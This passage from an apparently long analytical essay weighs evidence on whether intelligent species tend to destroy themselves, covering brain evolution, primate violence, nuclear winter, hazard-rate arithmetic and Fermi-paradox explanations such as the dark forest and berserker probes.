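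Experiments on guppies, small fish from Trinidad's streams, show that the effect is unreliable. Researchers bred some guppies for large brains and others for small ones, then put them in artificial streams with a predator. According to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), large brains improved survival in females but not in males, possibly because the large-brained males were also more colourful and easier to see.

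Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, tried the reverse. They studied guppies descended from ones that biologists had moved from a stream full of predatory fish to four safer streams. They expected brains to shrink, because large brains use a lot of energy and the guppies no longer needed them to escape. After roughly 15 generations (eight or nine years) in the safer streams and at least two more generations in the laboratory, brains had grown by about 12 percent relative to body size in two of the populations. In the other two, any change was too small to distinguish from chance. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that plentiful food in the new streams had relaxed the usual limits on brain growth. They also point out that large brains could still be very useful in the dangerous stream.

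Field studies also disagree. *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild* (2017) found that female guppies had larger brains where predatory prawns were more common, but that two brain regions were smaller where a certain cichlid fish was more common. *Annual variation in predation risk is related to the direction of selection* notes that other researchers have found smaller brains under heavier predation, or no relationship. Among primates, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) links changes in brain size to predation risk. It uses time spent on the ground as a proxy for that risk, which is reasonable, but life on the ground differs from life in the trees in many other ways.

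Even the favourable results concern modest changes in brain size, far short of the intelligence needed to build a radio. Sharks have hunted for some 400 million years without developing anything close to that intelligence, while elephants, which eat plants, are among the most intelligent animals alive. Predation is therefore clearly not sufficient for high intelligence, and it does not seem necessary for considerable intelligence.

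### Competition with one's own kind

The biologist Richard Alexander proposed a different source of human intelligence, and *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (Flinn, Geary and Ward, 2005) developed his idea at length. The brains of human ancestors grew by more than 250 percent in under three million years. Hunting, life on the savanna and an unstable climate are popular explanations, but many other species hunted, lived on the same savanna and went through the same climate changes without similar brain growth.

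Alexander argues that as tools and weapons helped human ancestors find food and fend off predators, those problems mattered less to who survived and had children. Other people came to matter more, until humans were "their own principal hostile force of nature". The people who did best could form alliances, guess what others were planning and see through deception. Because success depended on being cleverer than one's rivals, every gain in cleverness raised the standard for everyone else.

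Most evolutionary arms races run into an external limit. A male guppy with a longer, brighter tail attracts more mates but also more predators, and predation eventually stops tails from getting longer and brighter. Flinn and colleagues think that competition between human alliances had no such limit, because larger and better organized groups were also better at dealing with the rest of nature.

This is probably the best version of the first claim in premise 2, but it leaves out predators, which Alexander explicitly said were not the challenge that shaped the human mind. The theory also gives cooperation as large a role as conflict, since a person without allies loses. It still includes the kind of rivalry that exists between armed states.

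But rivalry that favours intelligence need not be violent. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* describes a computer model in which individuals repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with a partner or cheat. Better memory helps them recognize cheats, which makes subtler cheating worthwhile, which in turn makes better memory more useful. The result is an arms race in intelligence, although nobody in the model can injure anyone. By contrast, *Collective action and the collaborative brain* presents a model in which people first learn to work together by fighting other groups and later use the skill to hunt large animals, whereas Alexander had supposed that the hunting came first. Both models show only what could have happened.

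The field has no agreed answer. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, list about two dozen hypotheses about human evolution, of which social competition is one. Others include:

- foraging, where getting difficult foods rewarded planning, tools and long journeys;
- climate variability, where frequent changes favoured flexible behaviour over fixed habits;
- social learning, where a growing stock of skills and knowledge favoured brains that could absorb more of it.

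Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that many of the hypotheses are compatible because they answer different questions. They also propose a useful test, which is whether a hypothesis can explain why brain size rose, with pauses, over roughly two million years. A problem of fixed difficulty can't explain such a long rise. The problem had to keep growing, ideally because each solution made it worse. Both social competition and a growing culture would do this. Their own hypothesis is that people killed off the largest animals and then had to live on smaller ones that took more skill to catch. This comes closer than Alexander's theory to a literal reading of premise 2, with humans as the predators, but the difficulty it describes is getting food, not competing with rivals.

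If several of these can drive a long rise in intelligence, the fact that humans had dangerous rivals doesn't show that every intelligent species must have had them.

### Vinn's inherited drives

*Potential incompatibility of inherited behavior patterns with civilization* (Vinn, 2024) and Vinn's 2025 article develop the idea that a species brings its old drives into a technological society, which it can build far faster than its genes can change. This argument about self-destruction does not address where those drives came from.

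He considers the desires for status and for control over resources the most dangerous of these. They do limited damage in a small group without much technology, but in a society with industry and modern weapons, he argues, they lead to overconsumption, ecological crises and war. He thinks the others are less harmful but still risky. Curiosity may lead people to use a dangerous technology before they understand it, the sex drive may cause overpopulation, and the urges to nest and to provide for children may lead some people to take far more than their share.

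Vinn also makes an ecological argument. In nature, a population that grows too large often limits itself, for example because its members get in one another's way or eat one another. Vinn thinks the problems of a technological society are so unlike those of the ancestral habitat that they don't trigger these checks. He suggests that a civilization that can't solve this may inevitably die out soon after it develops advanced technology.

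He cites behavioural geneticists' finding that all psychological traits are partly, but not entirely, heritable. He also points to status-seeking and greed, which are familiar to everyone, and to wars and ecological damage. Religion has tried to restrain these drives (Christianity condemns greed and killing), while modern schools and businesses often reward them, calling them entrepreneurship and leadership. He concludes from this that present controls are too weak to ensure that civilization lasts.

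The first steps are reasonable, because it is hard to see how an evolved species could avoid having some drives that suit its past better than its present. But the heritability of a trait isn't a measure of how dangerous it is, and Vinn has no measurement that connects any of these drives to a chance of extinction. His graph of the number of civilizations in the Galaxy includes a "bottleneck" where the drives reduce that number, but the graph is labelled "possible dynamics" and illustrates the hypothesis without using data from any civilization.

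His argument is also wider than premise 2, because it includes overpopulation and overconsumption, which could ruin a species whose members never fight. Besides education and genetic engineering, he suggests AI systems that Vinn says could "monitor and guide societal behaviors", and he thinks more advanced species may have used brain-computer interfaces to reprogram themselves. A species that took either approach far enough would have escaped annihilation by moving towards rule by AI or merger with machines, which are the other outcomes in the pessimistic argument.

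### How violent humans are, compared with other mammals

If humans inherited a tendency to kill one another, their relatives should show signs of it. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Stone Age to the present. The mammal records alone covered about four million deaths (Engelhaupt, 2016). For each species, the team calculated the percentage of deaths caused by its own members, including deaths from fights, infanticide and cannibalism and, for humans, war, murder and execution.

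Almost 40 percent of the species had at least one recorded killing of this kind. Such killings caused about 0.3 percent of deaths on average across all mammals. Related species tended to have similar rates, so the researchers could estimate what rate to expect in a species from its place in the family tree. For humans the estimate was 2 percent, nearly seven times the mammal average.

Most of that comes from being a primate. The estimate was 2.3 percent for the common ancestor of primates and 1.8 percent for the ancestral ape. Lethal violence was uncommon among whales, bats, and rabbits and hares. This pattern is hard to explain by predation, because whales and most bats hunt animals, while many of the more violent primates eat mostly fruit and leaves. Gómez and colleagues found higher rates in species that live in groups and in species that defend territories, and humans do both.

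They then compared the estimate with what people actually did:

| Human populations | Share of deaths due to other people |
|---|---|
| Prehistoric bands and tribes | About 2 percent, as the family tree predicts |
| Bands and tribes in recent times | Higher than predicted |
| Chiefdoms | Higher than predicted, at roughly 8 or 9 percent |
| States | Lower than predicted |

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson read the figure for chiefdoms off the study's chart, in comments that Horgan published in *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*. The rates varied a lot within each type of society. Many fatal wounds also never touch bone, so counts based on skeletons can be too low, although Gómez and colleagues found no sign of this in periods where they could compare skeletons with written statistics.

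The human rate rose to about four times the predicted level and then fell below it over a few thousand years, which is too fast to be the result of genetic change. Whatever tendency people inherited, their political arrangements greatly raised and lowered the rate.

The pattern partly supports Vinn. As he would expect, drives that were tolerable in small bands became deadlier in larger societies with more to fight over. But the share of deaths caused by violence then fell in the largest and most technological societies. Gómez and colleagues attribute this to governments that reserved the use of force for themselves, a kind of cultural control that Vinn thinks ineffective. He could reply that a state makes murder rarer while building weapons that could kill everyone at once. That is true, but the argument is about weapons and the decisions of governments, so the share of violent deaths can't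 confirm or refute it.

Ferguson had a more basic objection. He accepted that the ability to kill one another is part of humans' evolutionary heritage, but this is different from an innate tendency to kill, and either could produce the same 2 percent. He also thought the study undermined the claim that people have always been at war, since its figure was far below the 15 to 25 percent of deaths that other scholars had attributed to violence in early societies. And he pointed to *Ardipithecus*, a possible human ancestor from about 4.4 million years ago, whose males lacked the large fighting teeth one would expect in a line of habitual killers.

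Another problem is that the total combines different kinds of killing. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) looked at 100 kinds of group-living primate, including humans. Researchers had seen infanticide in 65 percent of them, but adults killing adults of another group in only 22 percent, and adults of their own group in 19 percent. A male monkey killing an infant so that its mother will mate again is very different from war. If infanticide makes up much of the primate total, the 2 percent inherited from primates is weaker evidence about organized violence than it seems.

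### Gentle tempers and planned killings

Vinn himself provides some of the counterevidence. Human societies are exceptionally cooperative compared with those of other animals. People tend the sick, share food across generations and punish those who break shared rules, even when the offence was against someone else. Humans also form lasting alliances between groups, which the anthropologist Mark Flinn, in Live Science's *Is Stephen Hawking Right About Hostile Aliens?*, called unique among life on Earth.

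The drive for dominance also seems easier to restrain than Vinn allows. Great apes live in steep hierarchies, but most known hunter-gatherer societies are egalitarian, with weak leaders who help the group reach agreement. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* describes the usual explanation, that people who would otherwise be subordinate band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. If so, humans learned to restrain one of the most dangerous drives Vinn describes long before they had advanced technology.

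The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks our ancestors went further and changed the drives themselves. He distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, a planned attack. Humans have very little reactive aggression compared with chimpanzees, which is why a few hundred strangers can sit in an aeroplane for hours without a fight. Wrangham argues that people began to conspire to kill the most violent men in their groups, and that over many generations this selected against hot tempers, much as breeders did with dogs and cattle.

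The idea, known as self-domestication, is one hypothesis among many, but its general direction has some theoretical support. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* shows that when weaker animals gain enough by joining forces, a weak individual can expect to do better than a strong one. Selection can then favour less aggression and less fighting ability. In the models, this happens when the prize has a fixed size, such as a chance to mate, but not when animals compete for future dominance.

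A species could be peaceful from day to day and still be capable of massacres. In Wrangham's account, humans became gentle because they were good at planned killing, and war is mostly planned. Majolo and colleagues note that cooperation and advance planning make it easier to kill an adult. They suggest that other primates, perhaps excepting chimpanzees, mostly kill without planning, when a rival happens to be isolated. They also found almost no connection between everyday squabbles and killing. The correlation between mild fights with other groups and the killing of those groups' adults was about −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Killing adults of one's own group and killing those of another group correlated at about 0.5.

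The evidence on cooperation shows that Vinn is wrong to treat the drives as nearly beyond control, but it doesn't show that humans are harmless, because cooperation makes armies possible as well as the United Nations.

### Is a self-destroying species intelligent?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg notes in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019) that nearly all definitions of intelligence include the ability to adapt to one's environment. He recalls the people of Krypton, Superman's home planet, who ignored a scientist's warning and died when the planet exploded. He argues that however well they might have done on a test, letting themselves die out was the opposite of adaptive. On this view, calling a species that destroys itself intelligent is close to a contradiction.

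But Sternberg thinks humans behave rather like the people of Krypton. He cites climate change, nuclear weapons, the overuse of antibiotics, and air pollution that causes about 4.2 million deaths a year. Average IQ scores rose by 30 points during the 20th century, but this did not stop any of these problems. He concludes that IQ tests measure something other than adaptive intelligence.

One reply is that a trait can be adaptive in one environment and harmful in a later one. A taste for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce but harms many now that it is plentiful. Intelligence may likewise have helped human ancestors for two million years and become dangerous only in the last century. It could then have evolved by ordinary natural selection and still be capable of ending the species, because inventions such as nuclear weapons came too late to affect that selection.

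Sternberg's own account makes this easier to imagine. He widens the idea of adaptation to explain why cockroaches, which have survived for about 300 million years, are not very intelligent. In his view, an intelligent species adapts to its environment but also reshapes it and seeks out new ones. A species that keeps reshaping its environment could end up in one that its inherited drives don't suit.

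What helps an individual may harm the species. A general who designs a better weapon may be promoted for it, and a company may profit from pollution that everyone breathes. Sternberg considers this answer but finds it unsatisfying, partly because ideas of individual success vary so much between cultures. For premise 2, it may be simplest to accept his use of the word "intelligent", because the premise needs only species that can build powerful technology, whether or not they deserve to be called intelligent.

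### From one primate to all intelligent life

All the evidence about temperament so far comes from animals on Earth, and most of it from mammals. Even closely related species can differ sharply. Chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbours, but bonobos, which are equally close relatives of ours, had no recorded killings of their own kind when Ferguson wrote in 2016. According to Live Science, Wrangham and colleagues found that chimpanzee "wars" arise from territorial behaviour. Bonobos are less territorial and may also have more food. Since two closely related apes can differ this much, humans are a poor guide to a species with which they share no ancestor.

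Plant-eaters are not reliably gentle, so a technological species descended from grazing herd animals would not necessarily be peaceful, although a literal reading of premise 2 implies that it would be because its ancestors were prey. Gómez and colleagues mention that horses and hamsters sometimes kill their own kind, and *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) reviews killing that ranges from predation to infanticide. Being prey also explains less of an animal's character than people suppose. A horse becomes distressed when separated from its herd, but so does a dog among strangers, and *Nay to Prey* (2025) attributes both reactions to the animals' dependence on their groups.

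How violent the grazers would be may depend more on whether they had anything to defend. Grass is spread thinly over large areas, so their ancestors might have had little reason to hold territory, but they would have plenty to defend once they had farms and cities.

Flinn's theory suggests a stronger reason to expect intelligent species to be prone to violence. He contrasts human ancestors with caribou, whose most pressing concerns are predators and food. On his theory, caribou would undergo runaway growth in intelligence only if those concerns became less pressing and other caribou became their main problem. If he is right, any grazing species that built radios would have gone through a long period of competition between alliances, as humans did. This is the best argument for extending premise 2 to other planets, but it depends on social competition being the only route to high intelligence,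 which has not been shown even for humans.

Several of Vinn's drives would hardly apply to a species descended from animals like ants, in which most members of a colony never breed. A worker has no children to enrich and no mate to impress. Conflicts of interest would remain. Dawkins and Krebs describe an evolutionary contest between ant queens and workers over how much to invest in different offspring. But queens and workers need each other, so the contest gives neither a reason to destroy the colony.

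Relations *between* colonies could be different. Many ants fight neighbouring colonies to the death, and an intelligent species with that background might be far more ruthless towards outsiders than humans are. But if a single colony came to cover the planet, there would be no outsiders left to fight.

Vinn's general point applies to both these imagined species, since each would have drives that suited an older way of life. The grazers might panic together when they needed to think, and the colony might accept enormous losses among its workers as normal. But the outdated drive need not be aggression, or be fatal, for Vinn's point to hold.

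*Life, its origin, and its distribution* (2025) argues that we should not expect intelligent life elsewhere to share our psychology or habits. In a separate article on the search for alien intelligence, Vinn himself suggests that the most advanced minds might have no technological civilization at all. Such minds could be as aggressive as chimpanzees and never have the means to wipe themselves out.

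## How often rivalry would have to destroy a species

According to premise 3, a species with a standing rivalry *usually* destroys itself once it has powerful technology. Sagan and von Hoerner both held a similar view, according to *Too Early?*, expecting most civilizations to destroy themselves when they discovered nuclear power or a similarly risky technology. But a species can fight many wars without dying out, so the dangerous drives that Vinn describes are not enough to support the premise.

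### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Suppose one builds missiles only to deter an invasion. Its neighbour can count the missiles but can't be sure what they are for, so it builds some too. The first state now faces more missiles, so it builds more. Both have spent a lot of money and are less safe than when they started.

The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. It requires only weapons and uncertainty about the other side's intentions, so it could arise among the descendants of peaceable grazers as easily as among the descendants of apes. It therefore supports premise 3 better than anything about predators does. But its severity varies. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from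 offensive ones.

The dilemma explains why rivals arm themselves, but they may never use the weapons. During the Cold War, each superpower could answer any attack with a devastating one. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of research at the RAND Corporation, credits this "mutual assured destruction" with keeping an uneasy peace by giving both sides less reason to escalate. The peace depended on each side's weapons surviving a surprise attack. If one side had thought it could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, it would have been tempted to strike first, and the other to strike before that. The capacity to do terrible harm can therefore restrain rivals or provoke them, depending on details such as this.

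### From war to extinction

Even if deterrence fails, a war could fall far short of annihilation. It might cause civilization to collapse, with the loss of governments, trade and power grids, and the survivors might then rebuild. Extinction requires that no one survive, so a disaster that wrecked the world's institutions would need a further mechanism to kill the people still alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about disasters involving AI, but it applies to any weapon.

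Nuclear blasts alone could not kill everyone. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish writes that a one-megaton warhead does at least moderate blast damage over about 155 square kilometres. If all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads were that powerful (most are weaker) and no two blasts overlapped, the damage would cover just over 1 percent of Earth's land. Since people crowd into cities, far more than 1 percent of humanity could die. But Ladish points out that even a war between NATO, Russia and China would cause no blast damage in Africa, South America or Australia.

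Smoke could kill many more people than the blasts. Black smoke from burning cities might rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, describe simulations of a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes of smoke there. About 6 billion people would die of famine, assuming that international food trade stops and each country gives its remaining food to as many people as it can properly feed. A war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes would cut the world's harvest of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. The researchers suspect that such models underestimate the harm because they omit fallout, ruined transport, lost fertilizer and social breakdown. The models also omit damage to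 the ozone layer, but *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that skin-cancer deaths would be few compared with deaths from blast, radiation and famine.

Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise that high. A review by the US National Academies in June 2025 found too many uncertainties to settle how severe the effects would be. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

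Even 6 billion deaths from famine would leave more than a billion people alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI could kill everyone. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team concluded that setting off every nuclear warhead in the world would most likely not cause extinction. People are too numerous and too scattered, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species.

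Some of the people most likely to survive a nuclear war live on islands in the southern hemisphere. The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand 'best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse'* (2023) reports on a study that compared 38 island countries on 13 factors, including food and energy supply. Australia came first and New Zealand second, and the researchers expected pockets of survivors around the planet even in the most severe case. Boyd and Wilson think extinction seems unlikely because the effects on climate would be uneven and such islands are better placed to survive.

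The most pessimistic view comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, which predicts a decade too cold for farming and asks whether the few survivors could live in a radioactive, toxic environment. But it too calls extinction debatable. Present arsenals are therefore weak support for premise 3, even though nuclear war is the standard example of how a civilization destroys itself.

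Other weapons might be more likely to cause extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but his team thought a designed combination of diseases could kill nearly everyone it reached. The remaining obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1 percent, but worries about future wars that combine them with biological weapons and swarms of drones that hunt survivors in their bunkers.

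Survivors might also never regain advanced technology, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and oil. An intelligent species would still exist, so this would not be annihilation, though a distant astronomer might not notice the difference. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. In seven of the futures, civilization collapsed in every run, and in one it collapsed nearly ten times on average. Civilization in these seven was still active between 38 and 91 percent of the time. The model shows that a species' civilization could collapse repeatedly without the species going extinct. It can't be used to estimate how often a collapse is final, because its equations always restore some resources after a delay, and the researchers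 chose its settings to explore possibilities rather than deriving them from data.

### The arithmetic of survival

A small yearly danger adds up if it never goes away. The hazard rate is the chance of extinction per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stays at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000.

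If the hazard changes, we can add it up over time to get a total, H. The chance of surviving is then

S = e^(−H)

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 over the first century, the same 0.1 percent a year, but halves in each century after that. The total hazard is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which approaches 0.2, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent.

The hazard could also fall more slowly. In the last column below, it is 0.1 divided by the number of the century, so it is 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and about 0.033 in the third.

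| Chance of surviving for | Constant hazard | Hazard that halves each century | Hazard that falls slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 82% | 75% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 82% | 60% |
| 1 million years | practically 0 | 82% | 38% |
| Ever | 0 | 82% | 0 |

All three species face the same danger in their first century, so someone watching only that century could not tell them apart. Their prospects differ only because of what happens later. The claim that intelligent life *tends toward* annihilation therefore assumes that the danger doesn't fall fast enough to keep the total risk small.

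In Premise 3, "usually" means more than half the time, which requires H to exceed about 0.69. If the hazard halves every century, it must start at about 0.35, which is a 29 percent chance of extinction in the first century.

This hazard rate is for extinction, and the rate for war could be much higher. If a species had a major nuclear war every 200 years on average, and one such war in a hundred killed everyone, its hazard rate for extinction would be 0.005 percent a year. Its cumulative chance of extinction would reach one half after nearly 14,000 years and about 70 such wars.

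There is little evidence about how the hazard changes over time. *Contact Inequality* (2020) finds that a constant hazard fits the lifetimes of past human civilizations fairly well, which averaged 336 years, but acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative and biased. When those civilizations fell, people kept living in the same places, often under new rulers, so their lifetimes are very weak evidence about extinction. The paper also mentions an objection to assuming a constant hazard, which is that a species that has lasted a long time has presumably developed traits that help it last.

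*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) discusses Lindy's law, which says that the longer a technology has been in use, the longer we should expect it to remain in use, so the hazard falls with age. We can only guess whether this also holds for the species that invent the technologies.

*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) combines several patterns in one example, in which the hazard rises for 1,000 years, stays level until year 10,000 and then falls. Of 10 million simulated cases, half ended within about 800 years, but more than 1 percent lasted over a million years. The paper models signs of technology, which can outlast their makers, and its numbers are only illustrative. If species followed the same pattern, premise 3 could be right about the typical species while a minority lasted almost indefinitely.

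### Whether the danger falls

Some philosophers think that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a period of unusual danger that will end if we survive it. One reason to hope so is that people sometimes learn from near-disasters and build institutions to prevent the next one. Wong and Bartlett, whose model of accelerating crises the opening section described, give examples in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the hole has shrunk. The world's nuclear arsenal fell from more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War to fewer than 14,000. According to Robock and colleagues, fear of nuclear winter helped motivate those cuts.

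But institutions can also decay. New START, the last treaty limiting the largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in prospect. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Robock and colleagues say the world's nuclear stockpile is growing again.

Settling other worlds could reduce the danger more permanently. If each of three settled planets had an independent one-in-ten chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that all three died out in that century would be one in a thousand. That figure holds only if the risks are independent, and a war could spread between planets even if a plague did not. The settlements might also create a new security dilemma, since a ship fast enough to travel between planets could also be used as a weapon.

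On the other side, destructive technology tends to get cheaper. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilization in which E actors possess a technology that could end it. If each has an independent chance P of using it in a given year, the chance of surviving y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

If a thousand laboratories each had about one chance in 870,000 a year of causing the disaster, a civilization would have an even chance of lasting 600 years. If the number of laboratories grew by 1 percent a year, that period would fall to about 190 years, even if the risk from each laboratory stayed the same.

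The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry into the "vulnerable world hypothesis" in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one at home from sand and glass, someone among billions of people would have wanted to, and the police could not have watched everyone. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if invention continues, it will eventually produce such a technology, and that devastation is then extremely likely unless the world has become much better at preventing individuals from causing disasters and states from fighting.

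This is a good reason to doubt that the hazard will fall by itself, but it does not establish premise 3. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true. He also counted the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation, and a loss of that size is far from extinction. The hypothesis also excludes civilizations that manage to police themselves, though the policing might be so intrusive that many people would dread it.

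If the danger stays high, surviving this century is worth less than it seems, because a species that faces the same odds in every later century gains, on average, only a few more centuries. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, under a range of assumptions, pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

### The demand for universality

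People often use self-destruction to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, but that explanation requires much more than premise 3 does. Hart argued that a few survivors would be enough to fill the Galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) says that even if 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, this would do little to explain why we see none. At that rate, a hundred of Hart's 10,000 civilizations would remain. For an even chance that none survived, each of the 10,000 would need a 99.993 percent chance of destroying itself.

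Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, objects to explanations such as self-destruction because they need many separate local causes to have the same result. He prefers a cause that affects many planets together, such as a burst of gamma rays that causes extinctions across much of the Galaxy. Self-destruction would have to happen separately on every planet, among species with different bodies, temperaments and politics. It would have to destroy aggressive species, timid ones, and even an ant-like colony with no rivals left.

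Bostrom may have the best answer to Ćirković. Physics is the same everywhere, so if there is a way to destroy a civilization that takes few resources and is easy to discover, every technological species might find it, and that would be a kind of common cause. But the species would still differ in how many of their members wanted to use the weapon and how closely they watched one another. For example, an invention that doomed eight billion independent individuals might be harmless in a colony whose workers never act alone.

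### Attack from outside

One species could also destroy another. This counts as annihilation, but the victim may have no history of rivalry, so this case doesn't depend on premise 2. A single attacker could strike many planets, which partly answers Ćirković's objection.

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) supposes that life is fairly common and that species from different planets sometimes meet, often with fatal results. Inhabited planets are valuable but far apart, and hard to find unless their inhabitants advertise themselves. Natural selection across the Galaxy would then remove the conspicuous species and leave the quiet ones. The survivors might be quiet out of caution, or because they lack the interest or initiative to make themselves known. A quiet species might even destroy a noisy neighbour for fear that the noise would attract something worse.

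Kent raises the main objection himself. An attacker risks drawing attention to itself, because when a noisy planet goes silent, others may guess that somebody has taken it over and may come looking. If that risk deters every predator, noisy species are safe and selection no longer favours quiet. He replies that species would probably follow a mixture of strategies, some reckless and others very patient, but concedes that such a mixture might not produce a silent sky. Another difficulty is that a living planet can't easily hide. Earth's air has contained oxygen, a sign of life, for more than two billion years, so a patient predator with a good telescope could have found us long before anyone here considered keeping quiet.

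The "dark forest" takes its name from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, in which civilizations are like armed hunters in a forest at night. No civilization can tell whether another is peaceful, or whether the other believes it to be peaceful. Messages take years or centuries, and a weak civilization may have become strong by the time its answer arrives. The safest policy is therefore to stay hidden and destroy anyone you find. This is the security dilemma without the safeguards that eased it on Earth, such as inspections, treaties and hotlines between leaders.

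The reasoning fails if striking first isn't safe. To be safe, the attacker has to be sure of killing everyone, including those in settlements it hasn't found, and of leaving no trace for a third party to follow. A species that doubted it could do this might prefer not to attack its neighbours, much as the superpowers avoided attacking each other during the Cold War.

In the Berserker hypothesis, named after the killing machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction, one civilization builds self-replicating probes that destroy any life or technology they find. The hypothesis requires only one such civilization, not thousands of species that behave alike, because the machines could outlast their builders.

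The obvious objection is that we are still here. Machines that attack any sign of life would have had billions of years to notice Earth, and machines that wait in each solar system for radio signals should have heard ours. If they are slow or thinly spread enough to have missed us, they would also miss other species, and the hypothesis would no longer explain the silence. Nobody has data on how such machines would behave. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), which uses ecologists' predator-prey equations, recommends starting from the simplest models because we know nothing about alien technology or psychology.

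Berezin (2018) suggests in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* that the first life to travel between stars destroys all its competitors just by expanding, even without fear or malice, as a construction crew destroys an anthill. He argues that a single bad actor is enough to defeat the arrangement Sagan and Newman expected, in which sensible civilizations restrain their own growth and try to destroy any that don't. Since nobody has built over Earth, he infers that we are the first and will probably destroy everyone else, though he hopes he is wrong.

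Berezin assumes that life keeps growing and that no late filter stops it. He sets aside species that stay at home as irrelevant to the Fermi question, although such a species might survive for a long time. A more serious problem is that the sky would look empty to the first arrivals whether or not they later destroyed the others. His theory explains why any species at our stage would find that it was first, because later ones would never come to exist, but a peaceful expansion that settled every suitable planet early would have the same effect.

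It is also poor evidence for premise 3. An expansion that crossed the Galaxy in 10 million years would reach most planets with life before intelligent life evolved there. The victims would mostly be microbes, and the expanding species, the only intelligent one known to be involved, would survive.

### Endings without violence

Wong and Bartlett's theory of burnout has nothing to do with weapons. It starts from the finding that many features of cities grow faster than their populations. Wages, patents, crime and disease all rise roughly as the population raised to the power of 1.2, so a city ten times as large has about 16 times as much of each. In the equation that they borrow for the growth of cities, this leads to infinite demand for resources in a finite time. Only a major innovation can postpone the crisis, and it starts a new round of growth that ends in another. The time between crises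 is roughly proportional to

1 / N^(β − 1)

where N is the population at the start of the round and β is the power, here 1.2. If the internet has turned the world into a single city of 8 billion people, its crises should come about six times as often as those of a city of one million.

If some civilizations burn out and others slow down in time to avoid it, the distribution of their lifetimes should have two peaks, the second much later than the first. Neither kind would spread through the Galaxy, which could explain why we see no sign of them without assuming that war destroyed them.

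The theory depends on treating a whole planet as a city, which Wong and Bartlett acknowledge is an assumption. They also acknowledge that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth. Burnout is a collapse, and they think the survivors would probably persist and might build cities again. Burnout would therefore add little to the share of species that end in annihilation.

Depopulation would end the species. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) notes that women had 5.3 children on average in 1963 but 2.2 in 2023, and that a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. He calculates that if the average settles at 1.35, there will be about 10 million people in 2549 and 10,000 in 3002. If it falls to 0.6, there will be 10,000 as early as 2434. He expects much the same of intelligent species elsewhere, partly because a species at the top of its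 food chain needs fewer offspring. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects extinction in 2394 by extrapolating the recent fall in the ratio of young children to adults.

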